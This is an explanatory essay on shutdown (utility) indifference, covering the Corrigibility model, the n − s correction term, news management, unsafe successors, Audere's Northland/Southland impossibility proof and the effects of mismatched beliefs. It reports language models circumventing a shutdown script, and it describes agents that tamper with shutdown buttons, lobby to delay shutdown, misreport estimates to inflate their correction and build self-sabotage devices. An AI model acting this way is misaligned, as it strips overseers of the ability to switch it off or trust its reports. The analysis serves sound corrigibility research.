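# Whether shutdown indifference survives ambiguity and misspecified beliefs

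## What is shutdown indifference, and whose beliefs does it use?

Shutdown indifference, which most of the literature calls utility indifference, is a change to an artificial agent's utility meant to leave the agent with no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. The designer adds a compensating amount to the agent's utility from shutting down, chosen so that shutting down and continuing look equally good to the agent. Calculating that amount requires expected values, which depend on a probability distribution. It therefore matters what happens to the balance when the distribution is wrong, or when the agent has a range of distributions and cannot choose between them.

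### Expected utility and the shutdown problem

Expected utility theory is the usual account of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a probability function gives every state of the world a number between 0 and 1. An act's expected utility is the sum, across all states, of the utility of its outcome in each state times the probability of that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory's rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

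The probabilities are the chooser's own. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a unique probability distribution. Formenti (2026) recounts in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that later critics attacked this uniqueness.

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a motive to stay switched on, whatever its goal, because it will get less done after it shuts down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This motive creates the shutdown problem, which Thornley (2024) defines in *The shutdown problem* as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The problem concerns agents that can represent the button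 and influence its use. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero does not pose this problem, because it has no representation of people switching it off and could not stop them if it did.

Researchers disagree about how pressing the problem is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the standard arguments need many further assumptions to show that an agent on course for a catastrophe would be hard to stop. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. But when researchers at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent never cause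 its own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a disaster might do well to invite one. Shutdown indifference is more demanding, because it aims to remove an agent's motives both to prevent shutdown and to cause it.

### The three-step model

Most later work starts from the model in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. For each first action, the agent has a probability distribution over what it will observe, so its first action can change the chance of a press. For example, it might hide a fault from the programmers or block the button.

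The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal utility is a first attempt at describing what they want, and they do not fully trust it. The shutdown utility rewards shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a utility function that combines the two. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when the shutdown button is pressed. It must give no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. It must favour building subagents and successors only to the extent that they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise its normal utility.

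Some notation makes the difficulty plain. Call the futures without a press the running branch and those with a press the shutdown branch. Let q be the probability of a press, n the expected normal utility given no press, and s the expected shutdown utility given a press. All three may depend on the first action. If the agent simply uses the normal utility in the running branch and the shutdown utility in the shutdown branch, a first action is worth

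(1 − q) × n + q × s.

Suppose n = 7 and s = 0. The 7 might be the expected value of a project that the agent thinks has a 0.7 chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields nothing. The whole prospect is then worth 7(1 − q), which is 0.7 at q = 0.9 and 6.3 at q = 0.1. An act that cuts the chance of a press from 0.9 to 0.1 is therefore worth 5.6 to the agent. The agent would still choose that act if it destroyed up to about 6.2 of the 7 units in the running branch.

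Paying the agent a fixed reward for shutting down keeps it from meddling with the button only if the reward is just right. Soares and colleagues proved that if an act lowers the chance of a press at some loss in the running branch, the agent prefers that act whenever the reward is below a certain level. If an act raises the chance of a press at some loss in that branch, the agent prefers it whenever the reward is above a certain level. With the numbers above, suppose that meddling loses the agent 1 unit in the running branch. An agent that can cut q from 0.9 to 0.1 will do so whenever the shutdown reward is below 5.875, and one that can raise q from 0.1 to 0.9 will do so whenever the reward is above 7.125. Between these figures, neither agent meddles, but only because of the loss. As the loss shrinks towards zero, both thresholds approach 7 and the safe range vanishes.

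Setting the reward for shutdown too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that cannot press its shutdown button itself might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it.

In the example, a reward of exactly 7 would work. In practice, the right figure is hard to know when the agent is built, and it changes over time. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery. It now expects much more if the button is not pressed, so the fixed reward is too small and the agent has a reason to prevent the press. After a run of bad luck, the same agent would have a reason to get itself switched off. Thornley later proved a more general result that does not rely on utility numbers. Under some mild conditions on preference, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one will reliably try to prevent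 the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it.

### The correction term

The remedy that Soares and colleagues examine is a variation on a technique that goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. The reward for shutdown stops being a constant. In the shutdown branch the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction f, which depends on its first action:

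f = n − s.

The n in this formula is a bonus that compensates the agent for the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes the motive to prevent a press. Subtracting s cancels what the agent expects from the shutdown utility, which removes the motive to cause a press.

The correction f is not circular, even though it depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on the agent's utility, which includes f. By the time of the second action, f is already settled and adds the same amount to every available option, so it cannot change which option is best. An agent that sees a press therefore takes the action that is best under the shutdown utility, and s has a definite value before anyone computes f.

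The main result, Theorem 4 in *Corrigibility*, now takes one line. Put s + f in place of s in the formula for the value of a first action:

(1 − q) × n + q × (s + n − s) = (1 − q) × n + q × n = n.

The probability of a press, q, no longer affects the value of the agent's prospects. In the running example f = 7, so they are worth 7 whether q is 0.1, 0.9 or anything in between. The act that used to be worth 5.6 is now worth nothing. If the act loses the agent 1 unit in the running branch, the agent compares 6 with 7 and leaves the button alone. It would do the same for any loss, however small.

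The residual incentive, s + f − n, measures how far a correction falls short. It is the change in the agent's expected utility per unit increase in q, with n, s and f held fixed. In the example, it is −7 without a correction, so the agent loses from a press and will work against one. With f = 7, it is zero. A positive value would mean that the agent gains from a press.

The corrected agent maximises n, the value of its prospects assuming the button is not pressed. This has odd consequences even when the agent's beliefs are precise and correct. For example, the agent neglects the shutdown behaviour of its subagents. The theorem shows only that the agent will not give up value to shift q.

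### Where the idea came from

Armstrong began with a scenario in which someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI whose motives nobody fully understands at the first sign that it is turning on people. A clever AI that meant to defect would seize the detonator first. But if it valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to, because a plan that leaves the detonator alone is simpler and less likely to fail.

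To bring this about, Armstrong takes an event X with two outcomes, 0 and 1, and groups the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. He splits each group into E0, the worlds where X comes out 0, and E1, the worlds where it comes out 1. U(E0) and U(E1) are the expected utilities of each part, given that the world lies in it. The new utility function leaves the utility of every world in E0 unchanged and adds U(E0) − U(E1) to that of every world in E1. If E0 is the running branch and E1 the shutdown branch, the added term is n − s. Armstrong's theorem is that an agent with the new utility function makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X.

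The event in the 2010 scheme was harder to influence than a button is. Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay constant. One result of the measurement would very probably set off the explosives. In the later model, the agent's own actions change q, and the correction has to work despite this. Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits the 2010 report with the first proposal for the shutdown problem and with inventing the problem of utility indifference, but not with solving it.

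One advantage of the method is that the designer doesn't need to understand the agent's utility function, because the correction is a simple operation on whatever utility the agent already has. Armstrong suggests using even a crude, human-readable version of that utility to check whether the two branches have the same value. But the method also relies on the agent's own probabilities.

### Whose expectations?

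Both n and s are conditional expectations. The agent calculates n by averaging normal utility over the ways the world might go if nobody presses the button, weighted by their probability. In the example, the project has a 0.7 chance of succeeding. If that chance were 0.4, n and the correction would both be 4. So f depends on a probability distribution, although the formula n − s does not show it.

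The literature fairly consistently uses the agent's own probability distribution. Armstrong's definitions begin with the agent's initial probability estimate for every possible world. *Corrigibility* uses the agent's distribution over observations, and Arbital uses its subjective conditional probabilities. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), the compensation is the reward the agent would expect "on its own estimation" if it had not shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke are the most explicit, in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). They assume for convenience that the agent knows the true model of its world, but add that where its estimate differs from the truth, every method in the paper should use the estimate.

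The correction should use the agent's own beliefs, even when someone else's are much more accurate, because its purpose is to remove a motive, and an agent's motives depend on what it believes. Thornley makes the related point that the probabilities in the shutdown theorems represent the agent's beliefs, not objective chances. A correction computed from another distribution would balance the branches under that distribution, but the agent would still choose using its own.

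When the agent forms its expectation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a naive version of the scheme, in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent would expect once it has reached the point where the button can stop it. The agent then still has a reason to avoid that point if doing so brings even the slightest benefit. As a fix, the paper suggests rewarding shutdown with what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

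The agent must also give some probability to the button being left alone. Otherwise n is an average over worlds with zero probability, and calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong noticed this in 2010 and gave it as another reason for tying the scheme to a quantum measurement, whose outcome is never certain in advance. *Human Control* (2023), a later formal treatment, has a similar condition among those under which utility indifference produces an agent that follows shutdown instructions. It requires the agent's prior to give some probability to every instruction the human might issue.

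### False beliefs, ambiguity and missing models

An agent that satisfies all these conditions may still have a false distribution. For example, it may assign the project a 0.7 chance of success when the real chance is 0.4. The agent still applies the formula correctly, computing n = 7 and f = 7, so the branches balance under its own distribution. Any harm will come from the difference between the agent's distribution and the facts, or between its distribution and the one its designers had in mind when they set the correction.

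Another problem is ambiguity, which is uncertainty that the agent cannot express as a single probability distribution. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the classic example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black and yellow in an undisclosed proportion. When people can bet $100 on either red or black, most choose red. When they can then bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow".

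No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. If you prefer red to black because you think red is more likely, then you must also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", because yellow adds the same chance to each. The choices break one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between two bets not depend on a payoff they share. Yet the pattern makes sense, because in each pair people take the bet whose odds they know. The chance of red is known to be one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. The chance of "black or yellow" is known to be two thirds, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be anything from one third to one. Ellsberg reports that a number of sophisticated and reasonable people, including Savage, stuck to their choices after thinking the axioms over.

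Such a person has a belief set, which contains every distribution that gives red one third and divides the other two thirds between black and yellow. Suppose an agent with this belief set has a project that yields 10 if the next ball is black. Its n lies somewhere between 0 and 6⅔, and nothing in its beliefs picks out one value. The formula f = n − s therefore gives a range, but the agent's utility function requires a single number. Someone has to choose that number, and also a rule by which the agent ranks its options when its distributions give different rankings. One such rule, maxmin expected utility, ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over the belief set.

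An agent with a belief set may still be wrong about what belongs in it. Suppose the programmers press the button when they see the project failing, but none of the agent's models links the two events. Every distribution in its set then gets n wrong, and adding more distributions of the kinds it already considers will not fix the error. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) point out that decision theorists have often followed the statistician Abraham Wald in assuming that the correct model is on the decision maker's list. They drop this assumption and study a decision maker who has a list of well-motivated models but fears that none of them is right. This decision maker therefore also gives some weight to other distributions, with less weight on those further from the list.

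Formenti defines three terms that come from Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes under one fully specified distribution. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is correct, when the decision maker believes the set contains the correct one. Misspecification is the possibility that it does not. Formenti reads these as attitudes that a decision maker takes towards its own models. That reading is incomplete for shutdown, because an agent's models can omit the correct distribution without the agent suspecting it. An agent that suspects the omission can be cautious, but one that doesn't will compute its correction with full confidence, much as if it had a single false belief.

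Among writers on shutdown, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) come closest to these concerns. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they argue that a safe agent must reason under uncertainty and cope with preferences that leave some options unranked. But they propose to solve the shutdown problem by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, without a compensating term.

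### Equal branches and neutrality

The proof that q drops out includes an easily missed step from one property to another. The correction gives the agent the first property, equal branches, which means that it values the running branch and the shutdown branch equally. The designer wants the second, neutrality, which means that the agent's valuation does not change with q, so the agent will give up nothing to change q. Armstrong defined indifference as equal branches and derived neutrality from it in two lines of algebra.

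Those lines rely on the form of expected utility. If the running branch is worth A and the shutdown branch is worth B, the whole prospect is worth (1 − q)A + qB, which is a straight line in q from A to B. When A equals B, the line is flat, so this equality is enough to make the prospect worth the same at every q.

The step from equal branches to neutrality requires only part of expected utility theory, a principle Thornley calls Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. It says that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not care how probability is divided between them within a larger one. For example, someone indifferent between X and Y must be indifferent between a 10% chance of X with a 40% chance of Y and a 30% chance of X with a 20% chance of Y, if the remaining 50% is the same in both. Thornley finds it hard to see how giving up this principle could help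 keep an agent shutdownable. For a designer who relies on a correction term, giving it up is harmful, because no other principle leads from equal branches to neutrality.

Shutdown indifference can fail for an agent whose choices resemble those in Ellsberg's experiment. Neither Armstrong nor Ellsberg considers the following example, but it uses only their definitions. Suppose the agent receives 10 in the running branch if the ball is black and 10 in the shutdown branch if it is yellow, and the press is independent of the draw. Nothing favours either colour, so the agent values the branches equally and the correction is zero. If q, the probability of a press, is 0 or 1, the agent's chance of the prize is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. If q is ½, the unknown proportions cancel and the chance is exactly one third. An agent that prefers known odds and judges the prospect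 by its overall chance of the prize would therefore prefer q = ½ to either extreme. It would give up a little utility to tamper with the button and move q to ½, even though it values the branches equally.

An expected-utility agent would have a single estimate for black, which by the same symmetry would be one third. Each branch would then be worth 3⅓ to it, as would every mixture of the two. Neutrality still guarantees that the branches have equal value under either way of choosing, because q = 0 and q = 1 are the two branches taken alone. Under ambiguity, however, equal value may not imply neutrality.

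## What goes wrong even when beliefs are precise and correct?

Even with a single, accurate probability distribution, an agent with shutdown indifference will in some circumstances try to get itself shut down, build machines that ignore the shutdown button, or accept ruinous bets. It does these things because it maximises n, its expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that, until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, such an agent acts exactly like one without shutdown indifference that is certain nobody will press it.

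The agent may know that a press of the shutdown button is 90% likely and still choose as if it were impossible. The correction makes shutting down worth n as well, so the futures with a press never change how the agent ranks its actions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat a simpler version of this effect as a useful tool, which they call effective disbelief. Suppose an agent gets the same reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it does. It will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that thinks heads is impossible. They prove that the two agents behave identically if neither can influence the event. An agent may well be able to influence its shutdown button, which makes the effect more dangerous.

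### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fair coin. The agent gets 10 units of normal utility if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can either watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Watching is worth 5. If the programmers press the button, they do so for reasons unrelated to the coin, so heads and tails are equally likely in the running branch:

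½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

If the agent builds the arm, tails always leads to a press. The running branch then contains only heads:

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin is still as likely to land tails. The arm is worth 10 for any coin bias that leaves heads possible, so uncertainty about the coin doesn't cause the problem.

All of this gain comes from the correction. Suppose shutting down is worth s = 0. An uncorrected agent would gain nothing from the arm, which replaces the 0 it gets from tails with the 0 it gets from shutting down. The corrected agent receives f = n − s = 10 when it shuts down after tails. The correction is meant to compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down, but after tails it loses nothing by shutting down.

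An agent is managing the news when it arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed if things go badly, because its valuation counts only futures in which the button is not pressed. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be.

The same trick works in the example where a project has a 0.7 chance of yielding 10. On its own, the project is worth 7. With an arm that presses the button whenever the project fails, the agent values the project at 10, so it would give up almost 3 units in the running branch for the arm. It would also abandon the project for a far worse gamble. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 has an expected value of 0.0001, but the corrected agent values it at 100 if an arm presses the button after every loss. The agent would take the gamble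 and almost certainly be shut down.

The agent also has a motive to prevent button presses that follow good news. If someone has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the running branch contains only tails and is worth 0. Removing the arm raises the branch's value to 5. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers might act like this arm. If they would shut the agent down after seeing it achieve something that it values very highly but they do not, the agent has a reason to change their minds beforehand. An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that someone else presses the button.

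This problem may be avoidable. Soares and colleagues suggest replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning, and a commenter on Armstrong's *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* says that the causal version of indifference avoids the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke change the compensation instead. Their agent switches from one reward to another at a set time and at that point receives what it could still have expected from the old reward, given everything it has observed. They prove that the agent does whatever is best for the old reward until the switch.

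If a button press triggered the same payment, the agent would have no reason to prefer the arm. An agent that has seen tails expects nothing more from the coin, so its compensation is 0. The arm is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their design "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest cancelling almost all of the new reward, which gives the agent a small stake in the correction. In the notation used here, if the correction cancels 99% of s, an incentive of 0.01 × s remains. The agent would then have a slight preference about whether anyone presses the button, unless s is zero.

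### Successors that ignore the button

The second defect concerns the machines and programs that an agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Their Theorem 6 implies that it will not do so if this reduces normal utility at all. The agent prefers whichever action has the higher n, however small the advantage and however much worse the action is for s.

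Suppose the safe software takes slightly longer to write, so n is 6.99 with it and 7 without it. If someone presses the button, machinery running the safe software stops, and s = 0. Machinery without it keeps running, which is a disaster under the shutdown utility, so s = −1,000. The correction is 6.99 with the safe software and 7 + 1,000 = 1,007 without it. After a press, the agent therefore assigns a value of 6.99 to having the safe software and −1,000 + 1,007 = 7 to not having it. The agent prefers the unsafe software by 0.01 whether or not someone presses the button.

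The penalty for leaving the machinery running is still part of the shutdown utility, but the correction offsets it in full. A larger penalty only makes the correction larger. The agent might still write the safe software if doing so took no extra effort, but it would have no reason to prefer it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* reports the same failure in its naive version of indifference, which gives the agent no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour in subagents. Compensating the agent when its reward is switched, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do, does not help either, because their agent does whatever is best for the old reward until the switch and so will not use any resources to prepare for the new one.

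Soares and colleagues think this defect will be harder to fix than managing the news, because the refund is central to how the method balances the two branches. The defect also exposes a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that only maximises normal utility before a press would choose the unsafe software, so a designer who wants the safe software has to accept some loss of normal utility, though it is unclear how much. An agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

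### Northland and Southland

Both defects belong to one particular correction, but Audere (2023), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, showed that any formula faces a further limit. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* sets out two conditions that a designer might want an agent to meet, and proves that no agent can always meet both without having circular preferences.

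Under the "sane pure bets" condition, if two actions give the same probability of a press, the agent must prefer the one with the higher expected utility. This is one way to make precise the requirement that the agent otherwise maximise its normal utility.

Under the "weak indifference" condition, an agent must prefer one action to another if it has higher expected utility both given a press and given no press, however the two actions affect the probability of a press. An agent that violates this condition accepts a worse result in both cases to get a different probability of a press, which is what shutdown indifference is meant to prevent.

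The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland, in which the designer wants the agent to be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He also charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits. In the table, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the side the agent bets on.

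| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The two conditions together require four preferences:

- NS over NN. Both send the courier north, so the odds are the same, and NS has the higher expected utility. This follows from sane pure bets.
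- SS over NS. SS pays 0.1 more whoever wins. This follows from weak indifference.
- SN over SS. Both send the courier south, and SN has the higher expected utility. This follows from sane pure bets.
- NN over SN. NN pays 0.1 more whoever wins. This follows from weak indifference.

The last preference completes a cycle in which the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS and NS to NN. Audere shows how to build a similar problem for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

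An ordinary expected-utility maximiser escapes the circle by violating weak indifference. It prefers NS to SS, even though SS has the higher payoff whoever wins, because sending the courier north makes a Southland victory likely and NS has a high payoff if Southland wins. Textbooks warn against relying on this kind of comparison when an act changes the odds. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because she will have had more fun whether she passes or fails. Thorstad makes the same point about a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off for not having paid, whether or not he is jailed.

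However, designers may want an agent to ignore its effect on the odds of shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely they are to be shut down early or late, and argues that they could still be useful.

Soares and colleagues' agent breaks the other condition. Let a Northland victory stand for no press and a Southland victory for a press. The corrected agent considers only the column for a Northland victory, so it ranks the actions NN, SN, SS, NS, from best to worst. This ranking satisfies weak indifference, but it puts NN, with an expected utility of 0.1, above NS, with 0.8, although the two actions give the same odds.

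Audere illustrates the harm this can do with a bet in a sealed container that nobody will open until long after the button has been pressed or left alone. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. An agent that wants paperclips and has been corrected in the standard way accepts the bet even if a press is almost certain. If the probability of a press is q = 0.99, the agent expects to lose about 990,000 paperclips but values the bet at a gain of one.

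Under the compensation Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, the agent would refuse this bet if a press triggered the payment. The compensation would cover only what the agent could still expect after the press, and the lost paperclips would reduce that. But if the agent already held the bet, it would have a strong motive to prevent a press. It would therefore satisfy sane pure bets but not weak indifference, as the proof requires.

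Some readers doubted that a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, should satisfy sane pure bets. One commenter imagined an AI that uses nanomedicine to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies with human cooperation, or release a virus that boosts intelligence and also rewrites people's values so they never want to shut it down. If people are about equally unlikely to press the shutdown button either way and the virus gets results sooner, an AI that satisfies sane pure bets will release the virus.

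Another commenter proposed that the agent should care only about what happens while it remains switched on, because they did not want an AI planning how to secure good outcomes for itself after the button is pressed. This proposal breaks the symmetry that the circle depends on. Audere agreed that the two conditions are not a complete account of corrigibility, but replied that such an agent would stake a million dollars to win one cent on a bet that nobody will press the button.

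The virus example is a good reason not to demand sane pure bets in every case. The condition depends only on the probability of a press, not on whether people leave the button alone because they are content or because the agent has tampered with their minds. But Audere's reply is also persuasive, because other people have to live with the agent's losses after it shuts down. The unsafe construction software is a bet of the same kind, since it gains 0.01 if nobody presses the button and leaves heavy machinery running out of control if somebody does.

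### What the agent still refuses to pay for

The standard correction does achieve something more limited. The agent watching the coin could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if a second, unrelated coin lands tails. This arm makes a press just as likely as the first arm did, but the first coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails in the running branch, so n stays at 5. The agent will not give up any normal utility to build this arm, or to remove it if someone else has built it.

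The agent gave up value for the first arm because that arm changed what happens in the branch where the agent keeps running. It gives up nothing just to change q. Soares and colleagues proved this neutrality, assuming that the agent uses a single probability distribution both to calculate the correction and to choose its actions.

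## What happens when the correction is computed from wrong beliefs?

Shutdown indifference can fail when the correction is computed from one set of beliefs and the agent acts on another. This could easily happen if designers compute the correction before they switch the agent on, or leave the calculation to a separate program with its own model of the world.

### When the correction and the agent disagree

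Call the distribution behind the correction P and the distribution the agent acts on Q. The correction is then f_P = n_P − s_P, while the agent expects n_Q if nobody presses the button and s_Q if somebody does. The agent values its prospects at

(1 − q) × n_Q + q × (s_Q + f_P) = n_Q + q × (f_P − f_Q).

Here f_Q = n_Q − s_Q is the correction that would have balanced the two branches by the agent's own estimates. The residual incentive is f_P − f_Q, the correction the agent gets minus the one it needed. This is a short derivation from the definitions in *Corrigibility*, not a published theorem.

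Suppose the designers think the project has a 0.7 chance of yielding 10, so they set f = 7. The agent is certain that the project will succeed, so it believes n = 10 and s = 0. If the chance of a press is q, the agent values its prospects at 10 − 3q. Cutting q from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore raises that value by 2.4, from 7.3 to 9.7. Without any correction, the same cut would raise it by 8.

If the agent is more pessimistic than the designers and gives the project a 0.4 chance of success, its expected value is 4 + 3q, where q is the chance of a button press. It therefore gains 2.4 by raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.9. It has this incentive regardless of whose estimate is right.

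Mistakes about shutdown matter as much as mistakes about the project. *Human Control* points out that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. If the agent knows of such a danger and sets s = −3 while the designers assume s = 0, the agent will resist a press even if everyone agrees that n = 7. Some disagreements are harmless. If the agent's estimates of n and s are both 3 higher than the designers', the differences cancel, and a disagreement about q alone has no effect because q does not appear in the correction.

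A correction can also be worse than none. If the agent needs f = 3 and gets 7, its residual incentive is +4, compared with −3 with no correction. This happens whenever a positive correction is more than twice what the agent needed.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated what happens when designers set the compensation by hand. The simulated agent runs a car factory and can make ten cars per time step. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. It gets 1 for each electric car, before or after the press. The agent can also give up one car in a time step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman then tried seven other rewards for electric cars made after the press. The agent lobbied to delay the press when this reward was 1.5 or less, lobbied to bring it forward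 when the reward was 2.5 or more, and did not lobby when the reward was exactly 2.

A mismatch can also affect which projects the agent chooses, because the correction depends on the agent's first action. Suppose the agent could build a perpetual-motion machine. The agent knows the machine is worthless, but the program calculating the correction assigns it a value of 20. With s = 0, building the machine is worth (1 − q) × 0 + q × 20 = 20q to the agent. At q = 0.9 that is 18, compared with 7 for an ordinary project that the agent and the program value equally. The agent would build the machine and then try to get itself shut down, because it receives the 20 only if shutdown occurs.

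Some gaps in the beliefs used to calculate the correction could make the agent safer. The agent described earlier would not write safe software for its construction machinery, because the correction made up for the 1,000 units it stood to lose if the machinery kept running after a press. If those beliefs omit the possibility that the machinery might keep running, the correction no longer makes up for that loss. The agent will then write the safe software as long as it thinks the chance of a press is above one in 100,000. But if the unsafe machinery is already running, the same agent has a residual incentive of −1,000 and will do almost anything to prevent a press.

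Holtman found a milder version of this trade-off by deliberately giving the agent only 90% of the correction. The agent no longer built a second assembly line that could not be stopped, but it did a little lobbying to delay the button press. In the running example, a 90% correction is 6.3, which leaves an incentive of −0.7.

### When the correction uses the agent's own beliefs

If P and Q are the same distribution, f_P − f_Q is zero, and the agent's prospects are worth n_Q whatever the chance of a press. An agent certain the project will succeed gets f = 10, and one that gives it a 0.4 chance gets f = 4. Both are neutral about a press, even if the project is hopeless.

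This supports Armstrong and O'Rourke's unproven advice to use the agent's own estimates. They use those estimates to define the corrective reward, which compensates the agent when it switches from one reward to another. But their proof that this reward works assumes that the agent knows the true model. The result also holds for a mistaken agent if every expectation is computed from the mistaken model, because the theorem then describes what is best according to that model.

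Their main example shows how an agent can be both neutral and wrong. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people it thinks are old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can tell whether someone is an adult from their appearance with two-thirds accuracy. A human checks 1% of customers and penalises the robot for mistakes. Without a corrective reward, the robot gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. With the corrective reward, it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults.

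Suppose the robot has the evidence backwards and believes that young-looking customers are usually adults. The corrective reward, calculated from this belief, still removes the motive to hand out extra wristbands. But the robot now gives wristbands to the young-looking customers, about two-thirds of whom are too young to drink.

Holtman's design also computes the correction from the agent's own beliefs. When someone presses the button, the agent calculates what it could have earned from that point under its normal reward and subtracts what it can earn under the new one. Both calculations use the same probabilities the agent uses to choose its actions. In the simulations, these probabilities were exactly right because the agent predicted the future by running a copy of the simulated world. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at all, even when a single act of lobbying could move the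 button press by five time steps.

To describe an agent that is still learning, Holtman replaces the true probabilities with the agent's current estimates, both when the agent chooses actions and when the correction is computed. The proofs still hold if the estimates are internally consistent at each moment, even if they are inaccurate. Holtman also recommends that an agent with an imperfect model discount actions whose results are very uncertain, because it will otherwise tend to pick actions that look good only because of errors in the model. The same discount must apply to the correction. If the agent discounts its project from 7 to 5 when choosing what to do, but the correction still uses 7, the agent gains 2 per unit of q and will seek shutdown.

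The designer must also ensure that the correction uses the agent's actual beliefs. Asking the agent for its estimates is not enough, because the agent gains from a larger correction. If it expects 7 but can report 100, its prospects are worth 7 + 93q, and it has a strong reason to lie and to get itself shut down. Armstrong noted in 2010 that an AI would be much better than people at dividing up possible worlds for the calculation, but warned that delegating the task could be dangerous.

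An agent might create a mismatch even within a single set of beliefs. Holtman discovered this problem, which he calls virtual self-sabotage, while trying to prove that the design worked. To calculate s, the agent imagines a version of itself that has only the shutdown reward. The agent could build a device that inspects its memory and wrecks the factory if it finds only that reward. The device would go off in the calculation but never in reality, because the agent's actual memory holds the full reward function, including the correction. If this lowered the calculated s from 0 to −3, a correction of 7 would become 10, while the agent would still expect s = 0 in reality. In the simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press.

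Holtman considered preventing this by shielding the agent's memory from detectors. However, an agent with a mistaken theory of physics might design a detector that could never work while being sure it would, and Holtman notes that "what matters is that the agent believes it will work". A revised correction avoids the problem because it is computed using imagined agents whose memories all hold the full reward function, so a detector has nothing to distinguish.

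### What a neutral agent can still get wrong

The agent is neutral only about the event it thinks of as a press. Suppose it believes its shutdown button is a red box on the desk, when the real button is a switch on the wall. As far as the agent knows, the switch only cuts the power to its project. The correction does not cover that loss, so the agent expects to lose 7 units if anyone uses the switch. Reducing the chance of this from 0.9 to 0.1 is worth 5.6 units to the agent, the same as if it had no correction.

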